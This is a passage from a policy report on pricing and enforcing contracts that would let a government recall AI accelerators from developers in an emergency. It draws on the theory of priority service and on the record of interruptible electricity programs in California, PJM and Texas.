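This is indirect evidence about recall, because it concerns suppliers that might fail to raise money and contracts that might end altogether. A limited recall would put much less rent at risk. At $3 per accelerator per hour, the 100,000-accelerator cluster brings in $2.63 billion of rent a year. Suppose a caller could take 20,000 of its accelerators for up to 14 days, up to twice a year, and nobody paid rent on them during that time. The owner would lose up to $40.3 million, or 1.5% of the year's rent. If the caller paid the rent instead, the lender's position would hardly change, and the main issue left to settle would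 be the tenant's lost work.

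## How would an interruptible compute contract be written and priced?

The tenant's lost work is hard to price because only the tenant knows what its chips earn or what its research is worth. Economists studying electricity in the 1980s and 1990s found ways to make customers reveal such costs through the contracts they choose. Under moderate assumptions, a developer would break even if it were paid about $200 a year for each accelerator it agreed to give up in an emergency, which is less than 1% of the rent. Harsher assumptions raise this to about $5,000 and make the developer more likely to break the contract when asked to give up the accelerators.

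### A draft contract

Suppose a government agency wants the right to recall 20,000 of the 100,000 accelerators in the running example. The agency is the caller, the developer renting the cluster is the holder, and a cloud provider operates the machines. The terms below are illustrative.

| Clause | Draft terms |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The holder will free 20,000 accelerators of a named type, in connected blocks of at least 4,000, with the storage and network links they need. |
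| Trigger | The caller may order a recall once an independent panel certifies that a listed emergency has occurred and that the caller cannot rent suitable chips in time. |
| Notice | The holder has six hours from the order to save its work and leave the machines. |
| Limits | A call may last up to 14 days. The caller may make two calls a year, at least 60 days apart. |
| Payment | The caller pays a fixed sum per accelerator each year, plus a call payment for every recalled hour that follows a published rent index. The holder goes on paying its rent. |
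| Use | The caller may use the chips only for the certified emergency and may not rent them out. |
| Tests | Once a year, without warning, the caller may take 1,000 accelerators for four hours and run a job on them. |
| Failure | If the holder misses the deadline, the cloud provider frees the chips itself. The holder pays damages for any shortfall that remains. |
| Restoration | The caller erases its data and returns the chips in working order. If it returns them late, the call payment doubles. |
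| Customers | The holder's contracts with its own customers allow for reduced service during a recall. |
| Chain | The owner of the chips, its lenders and the cloud provider accept the same trigger, notice and limits. |

Under the quantity clause, the caller pays for the accelerators it receives, whatever the holder was doing with them before. Electricity programs often pay customers for using less than a baseline, an estimate of what they would otherwise have used. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (Mahuze, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a US rule on these payments can lead customers to inflate their baselines. If compute contracts paid this way, a developer could inflate its baseline by running pointless jobs before a recall.

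An independent panel keeps the holder's competitors out of the decision, but the six-hour notice would be pointless if the panel took a week to meet. One member on duty could issue a provisional certificate, which the full panel would confirm or cancel within two days.

The contract's limits on interruption resemble those in electricity tariffs. *Shift or curtail?* (2026), a study of flexible data centers, notes that real interruptible tariffs cap the total hours of interruption. Its model can also limit the size of each cut, the hours when it may occur, how fast it may change and how long it may last. With only a 336-hour cap, whoever calls the interruptions could use the hours in one block or in 336 separate interruptions, and a training run would have to restart after each one.

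The index needs a careful definition because published rents vary widely. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, found on-demand H100s for $2 to $12 an hour. AWS listed its Capacity Blocks at $5.97 per H100 in October, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, put the November median at $1.60 for a group that includes older chips as well as the H100. An index of a single chip would be safer. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes of this kind, which combine prices from many suppliers.

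The holder could owe its own customers a lot of money if a recall interrupts their service. The largest cloud companies guarantee 99.95% to 99.999% uptime, according to *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?*. Even the lower figure allows only 4.4 hours of downtime a year, and a 14-day recall lasts 336 hours. A holder that loses a fifth of its chips can often keep its service running on the rest, so a recall need not break the guarantee. But customers who signed before the recall contract existed haven't agreed to slower service, so the holder would have to protect them by giving up research chips first.

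Without the chain clause, a cloud provider could promise the caller chips in six hours while owing the holder 24 hours' notice, and it would have to break one of those promises. Power supply can cause a similar problem. In August 2026 PJM, which runs the electricity grid in much of the eastern United States, asked its regulator for permission to cut off power to some large new sites before calling on customers it pays to reduce demand. According to theCUBE Research, this would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more that don't have their own secured generation running by June 2027. A caller relying on such a site could recall the chips and find that they had no power.

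### Getting holders to reveal their costs

A cloud provider that has to interrupt some tenants would do the least damage by choosing those whose work is worth least, but every tenant has a reason to exaggerate the value of its work. *Priority Service* (Chao and Wilson, 1987) analyzes a solution in which the supplier offers a menu of contracts, each with its own price and probability of service. In a shortage, the supplier serves customers in the order of the priorities they chose. *Network Reliability As A Differentiated Product* (Kiesling) compares this to buying a place in line.

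Suppose a provider expects to run short of chips 4% of the time, or about 350 hours a year. It offers firm accelerators at $3 an hour and interruptible ones at $2.60, and tenants pay for every hour of the year, including those they lose. A research team that gets $5 of value from an hour of compute would gain $2.00 an hour under the firm contract and $2.20 under the interruptible one (96% of $5, less $2.60). An inference business that gets $15 of value would gain $12.00 and $11.80. The research team therefore chooses the interruptible contract and the inference business chooses the firm one, without the provider having to ask what their work is worth.

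The 40-cent discount leads only the research team to choose the interruptible contract, because it is more than the team's expected loss from interruption, 20 cents an hour, but less than the inference business's, 60 cents. With a 10-cent discount neither tenant would choose that contract, and with a 70-cent discount both would, so the provider wouldn't know whom to interrupt first.

Chao and Wilson proved a general version, which Gérard and Papavasiliou (2021), in *The role of service charges in the application of priority service pricing*, restate. Let v be the value a customer puts on service and r(v) the reliability it chooses. Customers sort themselves correctly if r(v) never falls as v rises and each customer's expected payment is

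T(v) = ∫₀ᵛ [r(v) − r(u)] du.

So each small increase in reliability costs exactly what it is worth to the customer who is only just willing to buy it. *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* (2026) explains that without the condition on r(v), a high-value customer could gain by posing as a low-value one.

Chao and Wilson also found that a few classes of service provide most of the benefit. *Mobilizing Demand Side Flexibility through Priority Service-based VPP* (Oren, 2021) gives an example with four classes, which have interruption probabilities of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%. A customer with a 10% chance each year of losing a chip for 14 days would lose it for 0.38% of hours on average, which falls between the first two classes.

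Priority service leaves no customer worse off than random interruptions would, provided that the supplier refunds its excess revenue equally to customers. A private cloud company would have little reason to give that refund. *Gainers and Losers in Priority Services* (2023) finds that a monopolist can use priority service to take so much extra revenue that every customer is worse off. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a regulator might want to check that the price of firm capacity doesn't rise when an interruptible option appears.

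The theory also assumes that one number can describe reliability. *A Bi-Level Optimization Formulation of Priority Service Pricing* (Mou, Papavasiliou and Chevalier, 2019) points out that losing power for five minutes every hour and losing it for one month every year give the same reliability. For compute, a single 14-day recall takes about as many hours as a 55-minute interruption every day for a year. The draft contract therefore limits the length and number of calls separately.

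Another assumption is that customers' ranking by value stays the same, which is doubtful for AI developers. A research team might accept a low payment to give up its chips in March, then need them badly in May to finish a model. Chao and Wilson (1990), in *Optimal Contract Period for Priority Service*, show that the best contract length depends on how long customers' valuations persist and on the cost of making new contracts. Developers' needs change quickly, so a recall contract should probably run for about a year, even if the lease on the chips runs for five.

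### Interruptibility as an option

*Markets and pricing for interruptible electric power* (Gedra and Varaiya, 1993) treats the right to interrupt a customer's electricity as something the customer can sell. Under its callable forward contract, the customer agrees to buy electricity later at a price fixed now, and gets a discount for letting the supplier interrupt a given amount of it. The customer has sold the supplier a call option, and the discount is the option's price.

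The supplier pays the strike price for each unit it takes back, so such an option is worth the average amount by which the market price exceeds the strike price. Suppose the strike price is $3 per accelerator-hour and rents are usually $3, but an emergency raises them to $9 for 336 hours once every ten years on average. The option is worth 0.1 × 336 × ($9 − $3), or about $202 a year per accelerator.

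Gedra and Varaiya proposed letting people trade these contracts until the moment of use, so customers whose needs changed could adjust. A developer could sell interruptibility while its chips were doing routine research and buy it back before a major training run. If another developer took over the obligation, the caller would be no worse off, as long as the replacement chips were suitable.

Pricing compute this way is harder than pricing many other commodities. Standard futures pricing assumes that traders can buy a commodity and store it, but an unused hour of compute can't be saved (杨, *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*). There was also no exchange price to use as a reference. The exchange company CME planned to start trading futures on H100 and B200 rental prices on October 5, 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*), but according to Campbell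 (*Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*), it couldn't get regulatory approval in time. At the end of October, the CFTC, the regulator, was still considering its approach after receiving more than 100 comments it had requested (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

A supplier with an ordinary call option would use it whenever the market price exceeded the strike price. An emergency recall right should cost less because the caller also has to wait for the trigger. The ban on renting out recalled chips preserves this discount, since the caller could otherwise profit by declaring an emergency whenever rents were high.

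### The break-even availability payment

The smallest availability payment a holder should accept depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance of a call in a given year, H the number of hours it lasts, c the holder's loss per accelerator-hour and k the call payment. In a year with a call, the holder loses c and receives k for each of H hours. Averaged over all years, its net loss is p × H × (c − k), so it breaks even when the yearly availability payment A is

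A = p × H × (c − k).

Oren's model of electricity customers leads to the same condition. A customer should agree to be interruptible if the payment is at least the probability of interruption times the net loss from an interruption, which is the value of the lost power minus what the customer saves on its bill.

For the running example, take a 10% yearly chance of one 14-day call. The holder's work is worth $9 an hour, three times its rent, and the call payment is $3, which covers the rent it is still paying. Then

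A = 0.1 × 336 × ($9 − $3) = $201.60

per accelerator-year. Renting the accelerator for a year costs $26,280, so the availability payment is about 0.8% of the rent. For 20,000 accelerators the caller would pay $4.0 million every year and another $20.2 million in a year with a full-length call.

Keeping the same chip idle all year would cost $26,280, less some savings on electricity. That is 130 times the availability payment and 87 times the caller's average yearly cost of $302, which includes call payments. For 20,000 idle chips, the bill would be $526 million a year. In return, the caller would get chips that nobody else was using and that no holder could refuse to release. Idle chips would be cheaper overall only if a holder lost more than $782 for each hour of interruption.

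A higher call payment reduces the availability payment without changing the caller's average cost. It also gives the caller a reason to hesitate before each call and the holder a reason to comply. But if k were greater than c, the holder would profit from being recalled and might want an emergency to last longer.

The caller doesn't know c, so it might ask holders to name their own call payments. *On the Design of an Insurance Mechanism for Reliability Differentiation* (Billimoria, Fele and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar system for electricity. Customers pay a premium for insurance that compensates them at a stated rate for lost power, and in a shortage the grid operator first cuts off the customers with the lowest compensation rates. A compute caller could likewise recall first from the holders who named the lowest call payments. The caller would have to charge holders more for naming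 higher payments, or they would all name very high ones.

### Harsher assumptions

The $9 loss is probably too low for an emergency. Calls would tend to come when compute is scarce, and the holder's loss at that time (c in the formula) may be far above its average. H100 rents rose 40% during the shortage described in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The investor Tunguz reported that B200 rents rose 114% in six weeks in spring 2026, and that every major model release since the previous September had come with or before a price jump. If the holder's loss doubled to $18 while the call payment stayed at $3, the break-even payment would be $504. An indexed call payment that also doubled would lower this to $403.

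Rents may understate the loss, because a developer can earn much more from a chip than it pays in rent. The analyst Hans Royal estimated that frontier inference in early 2026 would still be profitable at electricity prices up to about $53,650 per megawatt-hour, according to New Project Media's *Hans Royal's Compute Heat Rate illustrates what a megawatt is worth*. A chip that draws one kilowatt uses a megawatt-hour in 1,000 hours, so an hour of its time would be worth about $54. The holder would lose that much only if every interrupted request went unanswered, and a holder with spare capacity would lose less. In *Bits-to-Watts*, Billimoria and Byers (2026) used the prices of more than 75 types of cloud machine to estimate what compute users would pay for electricity, and found that the amount varied widely by region, time and reliability of service.

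A developer racing competitors might value the lost time far above any rent. Losing a fifth of its chips for 14 days would delay a training run by about three days if the rest kept working, or by the full 14 if they couldn't. If the developer expected the delay to cost it $1 billion, that would come to $149 an hour for each recalled accelerator.

The formula also leaves out costs that don't depend on how long a call lasts, such as rearranging jobs or losing customers who dislike any interruption. If F is this fixed cost per recalled accelerator, the break-even payment becomes

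A = p × [H × (c − k) + F].

For a large training run, F may be small, since the sudden stop calculated earlier cost $150,000, or $7.50 per recalled accelerator. Suppose F is $500 for an inference business. With the original $9 loss, this adds $50 to the yearly payment for a 14-day call, raising it to $252. For a six-hour call, the payment would be $53.60, of which $50 would come from the fixed cost. A contract that allowed many short calls should therefore include a fee for each call as well as an hourly rate.

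In the table, the call payment is $3 and any call lasts 14 days.

| Case | Yearly chance of a call | Loss per hour | Fixed cost | Break-even payment | Share of yearly rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | $9 | None | $202 | 0.8% |
| Loss doubles in a shortage | 10% | $18 | None | $504 | 1.9% |
| The other 80,000 chips stand idle | 10% | $45 | None | $1,411 | 5.4% |
| Frontier inference | 10% | $54 | None | $1,714 | 6.5% |
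| Delay costs $1 billion | 10% | $149 | None | $4,899 | 18.6% |
| Frontier inference, more frequent calls | 30% | $54 | $500 | $5,291 | 20.1% |

Even in the last case, the availability payment is about a fifth of the cost of keeping a chip idle. But it would come to $106 million a year for 20,000 accelerators, and a government paying that much would need strong evidence that it would get the chips. These figures are also based on average losses, and a developer that could go bankrupt from losing its chips for a fortnight would want considerably more, or wouldn't sign at all.

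### Who would sign

An availability payment should attract developers with plenty of work that can wait, but it may also attract companies that can't release the chips or don't intend to. The caller can't tell the two groups apart, and the second may be more eager to sign, a problem known as adverse selection. *Learning Large Electrical Loads via Flexible Contracts with Commitment* (2019) models a similar problem, in which a utility offers a lower price to customers who keep their electricity use within an agreed range and fines them when they don't. Some customers sign knowing they will go outside the range, because the discount is worth more to them than the expected fines.

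Suppose a holder plans never to release its chips. It collects $201.60 a year per accelerator and, with a 10% chance of a call, expects to pay a tenth of the agreed damages. It therefore expects to profit unless the damages exceed $2,016 per accelerator for each call, or $40.3 million for all 20,000. Even higher damages may not deter a company close to bankruptcy, since it needs the cash now and may no longer exist when the call comes.

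The caller can discourage such holders by demanding a deposit, or by withholding part of the availability payment until the holder passes a test. But tests interrupt real work. If the holder loses a net $6 per chip per hour, a four-hour test of all 20,000 recallable chips would cost it $24 per chip, about an eighth of the availability payment. If the caller instead tests 1,000 chips, picked at random on the day, the average cost falls to $1.20 per recallable chip. The smaller test would show whether the handover works, but perhaps not whether the holder could hand over all 20,000 chips at once.

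### When a holder would rather pay than comply

A holder that complies with a call loses H × (c − k) per accelerator. A holder that refuses keeps using its chips, forgoes the call payment and pays the agreed damages. On cost alone, a holder will comply only if the damages exceed H × (c − k). In the original example this is again $2,016, so damages of $3,000 would be enough. But if the chips are earning $54 an hour when the order arrives, complying costs $17,136, and the holder would rather pay the $3,000. A fixed penalty based on ordinary conditions is therefore weakest in a shortage, when the caller most needs the chips.

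Damages that rose with rents would help. Very large damages would too, but US courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum far out of proportion to the likely harm. A failed emergency response could do enormous harm, which would help the caller defend a high figure, but a court might not accept an estimate of that harm.

The holder may know that its chips are running something more valuable than the caller's work, such as a service that hospitals depend on. Letting the holder pay damages instead of handing over the chips may then leave everyone better off, if the caller can use the money to rent other chips. This doesn't work when there are no other chips to rent, which is one of the draft contract's conditions for a recall.

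The alternative is to require the holder to release the chips even if it would rather pay damages. A court could order this, but the emergency might be over before it ruled. The draft contract instead relies on the cloud provider, which can shut off the holder's machines when the notice period ends, as it already does with spot customers. A provider might hesitate to cut off one of its largest customers, so it would need its own duty to the caller and protection from claims by the holder. If the holder runs its own data center, as SpaceXAI does, nobody else can free the chips, and the caller would have to depend on damages and the courts.

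The contract could also let a holder find another customer to be interrupted in its place. Mahuze and colleagues propose a market in which electricity customers who face cuts can pay others to take on part of those cuts. In simulations on three test grids, the total value of the power that customers still received was 1.41 to 1.83 times as high as when every customer lost the same proportion of its power. This result assumes that customers bid honestly, and the payments that would make honest bidding their best strategy might need a subsidy.

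For compute, suppose that two developers each owe 10,000 accelerators for 14 days, and that one loses $54 an hour on each chip it gives up while the other loses $9. If the second developer supplied all 20,000, their combined loss would be $151 million lower, and the first could easily afford to pay the second to take on its share. The caller would still get 20,000 accelerators, but they would have to be the right type and close enough together for its work. The caller would need to approve possible substitutes before any emergency, because six hours is very little time to check whether another company's chips are suitable.

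## Do interruptible electricity contracts deliver when called?

Electricity customers who are paid to accept interruptions often deliver less than they promised. Some programs have received nearly all the reductions they paid for, but others received two-thirds or less. In one program, customers received a score of 130% on a day when they cut their use by only 29% of the expected amount. Utilities have offered these contracts since at least the mid-1980s, which makes them the closest long-running test of an interruptible compute contract. Customers collect a discount or a regular payment, may go years without a call, and then have to give up electricity when it is scarce.

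Utilities and grid operators measure the capacity of these programs, known as demand response, in megawatts. One megawatt supplies about 1,000 homes in California. It also supplies about 1,000 accelerators, not counting cooling, so the 20,000 accelerators in the running example would draw about 20 megawatts. In the table, the expected reduction is the amount the utility or grid operator was counting on.

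| Event | Expected (megawatts) | Delivered (megawatts) | Payments | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California Edison, 2000 | 1,800 | About 1,200 | $180 million in discounts that year | $92 million |
| California, high-demand days in summer 2022 | About 1,875 | A third was unavailable, and the rest met about 67% of its schedule | Mainly for being available | Little for failing to deliver |
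| PJM, December 24, 2022 | 7,323 | 2,158 | $86 million in bonuses over two days, besides regular payments | $1.3 million over two days |
| Texas, September 6, 2023 | 1,024 | 1,019, but about 60% had probably stopped before the call | $52 million that year | $5 million in reduced payments |

### California in 2000 and 2001

Southern California Edison gave large customers about 15% off their electricity rates for agreeing to cut their use within 30 minutes of a call, up to 25 times or 150 hours a year. Edison made its first call of the 1990s in 1998, so for years customers got the discount without having to cut their use. In 2000, it made 20 calls. About a third of the load that customers had agreed to cut stayed on, according to the *Energy Division's Report on Interruptible Programs and Rotating Outages* (2001), by staff of the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator.

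The staff concluded that many of these customers should never have signed up. About 78% had listed more than 99% of their load as interruptible, which got them the largest discount. Process industries cut more than 90% of the load they had committed to cut, but hospitals cut only 40% and two nursing homes cut 2%.

Pacific Gas & Electric, which serves northern California, had a compliance rate of 96% in the same year. It had called on its customers in almost every year since 1992, which probably discouraged customers who couldn't comply from staying in the program. But its program had a smaller share of hospitals and schools, so the regular calls may not explain all of the difference.

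San Diego Gas & Electric had about 40 megawatts of reliable interruptible load. In 2000 a calculation error set its interruptible rate too low, and another 34 megawatts joined. Most of the new customers failed to cut their use when the utility called. This was something close to adverse selection, which is also a risk for anyone who relies on similar contracts to obtain compute in an emergency.

Edison's penalty was $7 per kilowatt-hour, so a customer that ignored all 150 hours of calls would have owed about $1.05 million per megawatt, roughly ten times its yearly discount. The penalties didn't help much with customers who had no way to comply, and they became politically hard to collect. In January 2001 the calls became almost continuous, and Pacific Gas & Electric used up its 100 hours for the year within four weeks. On January 26 the CPUC suspended the penalties because customers had to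 choose between closing their businesses and paying fines that might ruin them. *California within 300 Mw of outages; PUC seeks interruptible input* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2001) reported that Edison's customers then had little inclination to switch off. A forecast for that summer assumed no interruptible load.

Customers also wanted to leave. About 124 megawatts left Pacific Gas & Electric's program in November 2000, after a summer with an average of 28.5 hours of interruptions. The CPUC blocked Edison's customers from leaving that autumn but relented the following April. *Decision 01-04-006* (2001) let them backdate their exit to November 1 by repaying the discounts they had received since then, with no penalties for that period. The commission reasoned that no customer could have foreseen a crisis on this scale. For those who stayed, it limited calls to one six-hour event a day, four a week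 and 40 hours a month.

For anyone calling in compute during an emergency, this retreat is at least as worrying as the missing third. The customers had signed voluntarily and taken the discount for years, but the government still excused them when the emergency came. A developer whose models run in hospitals could also ask to be excused, with some justification.

### California's heat waves

California had rotating outages again in August 2020, and in September 2022 a heat wave led its grid operator, California ISO, to declare its highest level of emergency alert. By then utilities could count demand response toward the capacity they must secure in advance. On the high-demand days of 2022, about a third of the demand response they had counted was unavailable in the critical evening hours, according to *Demand response issues and performance 2022* (2023), a report by California ISO's market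 monitors. Some programs didn't run on weekends or holidays, and three of the worst days fell on Labor Day weekend.

The available capacity delivered about 67% of its scheduled reductions. If the operator had scheduled all of it and performance had stayed the same, the state would have received less than half of the capacity it had counted. The monitors had found similar problems in 2020 and 2021. In 2023 more of the capacity was available, but it still delivered less than the operator ordered, according to California ISO's *Report on Demand Response Issues and Performance* (2024).

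Utility-run programs met 88% of their schedules in 2022, while programs run by outside companies met 45%. The outside companies generally faced a penalty if they failed to offer their capacity to the market, and on ordinary days they offered about 90% of it. They lost much less money if they failed to deliver it, because most of their income came from being available. The monitors recommended a penalty tied to performance.

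The utilities' better result is weak evidence that the 2001 reforms helped, because much of their capacity came from the Base Interruptible Program, which the CPUC set up that year. But the providers reported these figures themselves, and some did not submit the data the operator needed to check them.

### PJM in Winter Storm Elliott

PJM, the eastern grid operator, called on demand response across its whole area on December 23 and 24, 2022, when extreme cold had disabled many power plants. Its two measurements of the response differed greatly.

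PJM decided whether a customer had met its obligation by comparing the customer's use with its share of demand at the seasonal peak. Suppose a factory uses 10 megawatts at the peak and promises to drop to 4. If it has already closed for Christmas and is using 3, it meets its obligation without cutting its use any further. By this measure, customers delivered 119% of their commitments on the first day and 130% on the second.

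To calculate energy payments, PJM compared each customer's use with an estimate of what it would otherwise have used in that hour. By this measure, customers cut 945 megawatts on the first day and 2,158 on the second, according to PJM's *Load Management Report 2022/2023* (2023). The companies managing these customers had told PJM to expect cuts of 4,376 and 7,323 megawatts. PJM's dispatchers, who use those forecasts to decide what else to do, therefore got 22% and 29% of the reductions they expected.

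The customers who had already closed kept their promise to stay below a certain level of use, but that promise was the wrong thing for PJM to buy. PJM paid demand response $86 million in bonuses and charged $1.3 million in penalties. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) later recommended examining whether the measured performance and the bonuses reflected the real benefit to the grid. O'Neill's *Load Management and PRD Performance* (2023) reported that a separate group of customers, who had promised to cut their use automatically when prices rose, delivered only 42% and 54% of their commitments, even on the generous measure.

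Most of the storm's penalties fell on power plants. They faced about $1.8 billion in charges, and the roughly 750 resources involved stood to lose 83% of their capacity income for the year, according to Utility Dive. Federal regulators let PJM spread the bills over nine months to reduce the risk of defaults (ScottMadden's *Winter Storm Elliott*). The owners challenged the charges, and a settlement later cut the total by about a third.

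A discount of that size could change a compute holder's decision. In the earlier example, a holder that expected to negotiate a third off the $3,000 damages per accelerator would anticipate paying $2,000, slightly less than the $2,016 cost of complying.

### Texas during and after Winter Storm Uri

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has run an Emergency Response Service since 2007. Participants agree to cut their use, or to run their own generators, within 10 or 30 minutes of a call. ERCOT called on them early on February 15, 2021, as Winter Storm Uri was disabling power plants and gas supplies, and it got roughly the 1,100 megawatts they had promised. Participants who had agreed to cut their use delivered more than they had promised, but those who had agreed to run generators delivered less than half of their roughly 300 megawatts. Some ran out of fuel, and others were on circuits that utilities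 had switched off in the same emergency.

The service was far too small for the crisis. Later that day, ERCOT had to order utilities to cut off 20,000 megawatts of ordinary customers. The service was also too short, because the shortage lasted for days. ERCOT's February *PRS Report* (2021) says participants owed eight hours of interruption per contract term, plus up to four more if a call was still running. Some participants owed nothing for part or all of the event because they had scheduled maintenance. ERCOT's August *PRS Report* (2021) proposed ending that exemption.

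A compute reserve could fail in the same way as the generators. If the emergency were an attack on a cloud company, the recallable accelerators might be inside that company. A caller would be safer if the holders used different clouds on different parts of the grid.

Texas then put more money into the service. ERCOT can now spend $75 million a year on it, plus $25 million to renew contracts whose hours run out, and can contract for up to 24 hours of interruption in a term. It also tests participants without warning. ERCOT's *2023 Annual Report on Emergency Response Service* (2024) lists 494 tests in the 2023 program year, 159 of which failed. In a real emergency on September 6, 2023, the service scored 99.5%.

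That score is less impressive than it looks, because ERCOT wrote in its *NPRR Comments* (2026) that about 60% of the contracted capacity had already stopped using power before its last call. The comments date this call to August 6, 2023, but the annual report lists calls only on August 17 and September 6, so ERCOT probably meant the September call. If so, only about 400 of the 1,019 megawatts were cut in response to the call.

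By 2026 many cryptocurrency miners had signed interruptible contracts. They switch off when electricity is expensive, which is usually before an emergency is declared. ERCOT estimated that up to 79% of its contracted capacity would already be off at the next call, so an operator expecting more than 2,000 megawatts might get less than 500.

### Baselines and how customers game them

Nobody can measure how much electricity a customer would have used without a call, so programs estimate this baseline, usually from the customer's use on earlier days. A customer can profit by raising the baseline or by getting paid for a reduction it would have made anyway.

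Rumford Paper Company, a Maine mill that normally generated most of its own electricity, is an example of the first method. Federal investigators concluded that the mill ran its generators less while a New England program was setting its baseline, and bought the difference from the grid. When the mill returned to its normal level of generation, the program paid it for reducing its purchases. In a 2013 settlement, Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and give up about $2.8 million.

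The Texas miners used the second method, which the rules allowed. ERCOT had designed an alternative baseline for machines such as electric arc furnaces, whose power use swings widely in normal operation. This baseline compares a customer's average use over the whole contract period with the amount the customer has promised to cut. Suppose a miner uses 20 megawatts half the time and nothing the other half, when prices are high. Its average is 10 megawatts, so it can sell a reduction of 10 megawatts and pass during a call by using nothing, as it would have done anyway. ERCOT described a real participant that used almost no power for close to half of the period and still passed, although it had been available only 53% of the time when measured interval by interval.

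In 2026 ERCOT proposed to let customers use the alternative baseline only if their power use varies for reasons unrelated to price. It would also judge availability separately for each part of the day, so that a customer couldn't make up for missing the risky evening hours by being available at night. Some companies that manage participants objected, including Voltus, which argued that the test would exclude reliable customers who don't respond to prices, and that harsher penalties would drive participants away and raise costs. ERCOT replied that the miners would probably keep switching off at high prices without being paid for it, and that removing them would leave more money for customers who wouldn't otherwise switch off. Its technical committee unanimously recommended the change in August, according to ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026).

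For incident response, the draft contract avoids baselines by paying for the accelerators received. An accelerator that was idle before the call is as useful to the caller as a busy one, whereas a factory that has already shut down has no demand left to cut. The caller may still have wasted its availability payment, since it could perhaps have rented the idle accelerator without the contract. A pause is easier to game. If developers promised to cut their research compute by a fifth, somebody would have to decide how much they would otherwise have used, and each developer would gain by expanding its research just before the baseline was measured.

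### New rules for data centers

Governments and grid operators now want data centers to accept interruptions too. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their load when the state is short of power. The 100,000 accelerators in the running example would exceed that threshold. The law also requires ERCOT to create a paid demand-reduction service for large users, excluding those that already cut back in response to wholesale prices. Texas regulators were still developing that service in July 2026. The exclusion doesn't legally apply to the older emergency service, but ERCOT cited it as a sign that legislators don't want to pay customers for what they would do anyway.

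Other arrangements offer a data center a faster grid connection instead of cash. Semafor's *US energy department takes new steps to power AI data centers* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told federal regulators to consider giving priority to large new users that can quickly raise or lower their demand. PJM's August 2026 proposal is less voluntary, since it would cut off some large new sites before the customers it pays to reduce demand. Google also agreed in 2025 to reduce machine-learning work when demand is high, under agreements with the utilities Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority.

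A fast connection is a valuable reward, but the data center gets all of it at the start. The utility needs another way to make the site comply years later, such as a switch the utility controls or the right to disconnect the site. Edison's customers were in a similar position in 2000 because they had already received most of their discounts.

These arrangements could make a compute recall easier, because a data center that must cut its load on request has a reason to sort its jobs by urgency and practice stopping them, as the operators did in the Phoenix trial. Like the technical trials, though, the arrangements don't let anyone else use the chips.

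The two kinds of interruption could also conflict. A developer might sell the same flexibility to both a utility and a compute caller, and both might call during the same heat wave. The caller would then want to run accelerators that the utility wanted to switch off. California barred customers in its utilities' programs from joining some of the grid operator's programs with the same load. A compute contract could address the conflict by requiring the developer to disclose what it has promised the utility and to keep enough firm power for the recallable chips.

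### Applying the lessons to compute

Unannounced tests seem worthwhile. Before 2023, the companies that managed PJM's customers scheduled their own tests and could retest some of the customers that failed. In the 2019–20 program year, customers delivered 150% of commitments in tests but 78% in a real event. A third of the unannounced tests in Texas ended in failure, which is much more useful to know. The draft contract's surprise test of 1,000 accelerators is closer to the Texas approach.

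The contract should also pay for what the caller needs. PJM needed customers to reduce demand, but it measured whether their electricity use was below a set level. A compute contract that only obliged the holder to stop using 20,000 accelerators would repeat this mistake, because the chips might be faulty, badly connected or still locked. The caller could instead count an accelerator as delivered only when it has completed a standard job at an agreed speed, and pay for the hours it works after that.

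Limits on calls are harder to copy. In June 2022 PJM called on customers in one small area three days in a row, and they delivered 97%, then 86%, then 66% of their commitments. This is weak evidence, but it fits what happened in California, where customers who had tolerated occasional calls couldn't cope with daily ones. The draft contract allows a single call of 336 hours, more than twice what Edison could demand in a year. Electricity programs have little record of interruptions that long. The CPUC's staff suggested asking for half as much load for twice as long, and a caller running inference could similarly take 10,000 accelerators for 28 days.

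Penalties have to cover delivery as well as availability, and they have to be low enough that a government would collect them. They should also take effect early. If the caller withheld each quarter's availability payment after a failed test, the holder would lose money in ordinary times, when nobody is likely to argue for waiving the penalty. Expelling a holder that misses several calls would be a mistake. The CPUC rejected such a rule because customers could have missed calls on purpose to leave the program.

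Edison didn't need penalties for one group of customers because it controlled their air conditioners by radio. These customers had agreed in advance and didn't have to do anything during a call. The cloud provider's power to shut off a holder's machines would work in much the same way.

### How compute differs from electricity

When one customer stops using a megawatt, it is immediately available to everyone else on the same part of the grid, and a meter can record the reduction every few minutes. Recalled accelerators, by contrast, differ in type and need preparing for a new user.

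Partial delivery is also worth more in electricity than in some uses of compute. Edison's 1,200 megawatts helped California avoid many outages, though it had counted on 1,800. Inference is similar, because a caller that receives 12,000 accelerators instead of 20,000 can still answer about 60% as many requests. The caller could also plan for shortfalls. If it expected holders to deliver 62%, as Edison's customers did in 2000, it could sign up about 32,300 accelerators and expect to receive 20,000. At the original break-even payment of $201.60, this would raise its yearly cost from $4.0 million to $6.5 million, which is still far less than the cost of keeping chips idle. But if the caller has to retrain a dangerous model on one connected block of 20,000 accelerators, 12,000 may be useless.

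Discounts for interruptible electricity can't be used to estimate what a compute holder would accept for interruptible compute. Pacific Gas & Electric's discount came to $84,000 a year per megawatt, or about $84 a year for the roughly one kilowatt that an accelerator draws, while renting the accelerator costs $26,280 a year.

Grid operators also benefit from having many customers. Edison had nearly 1,500 in its program and PJM had more than two million, so a few refusals hardly changed the total reduction in demand. A compute caller might have contracts with only three or four developers, and one refusal could remove a third of its capacity in a day. With so few developers, though, the caller could test each one every year and get to know the engineers who would take its call.

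## What can priority-rating laws compel compute providers to do?

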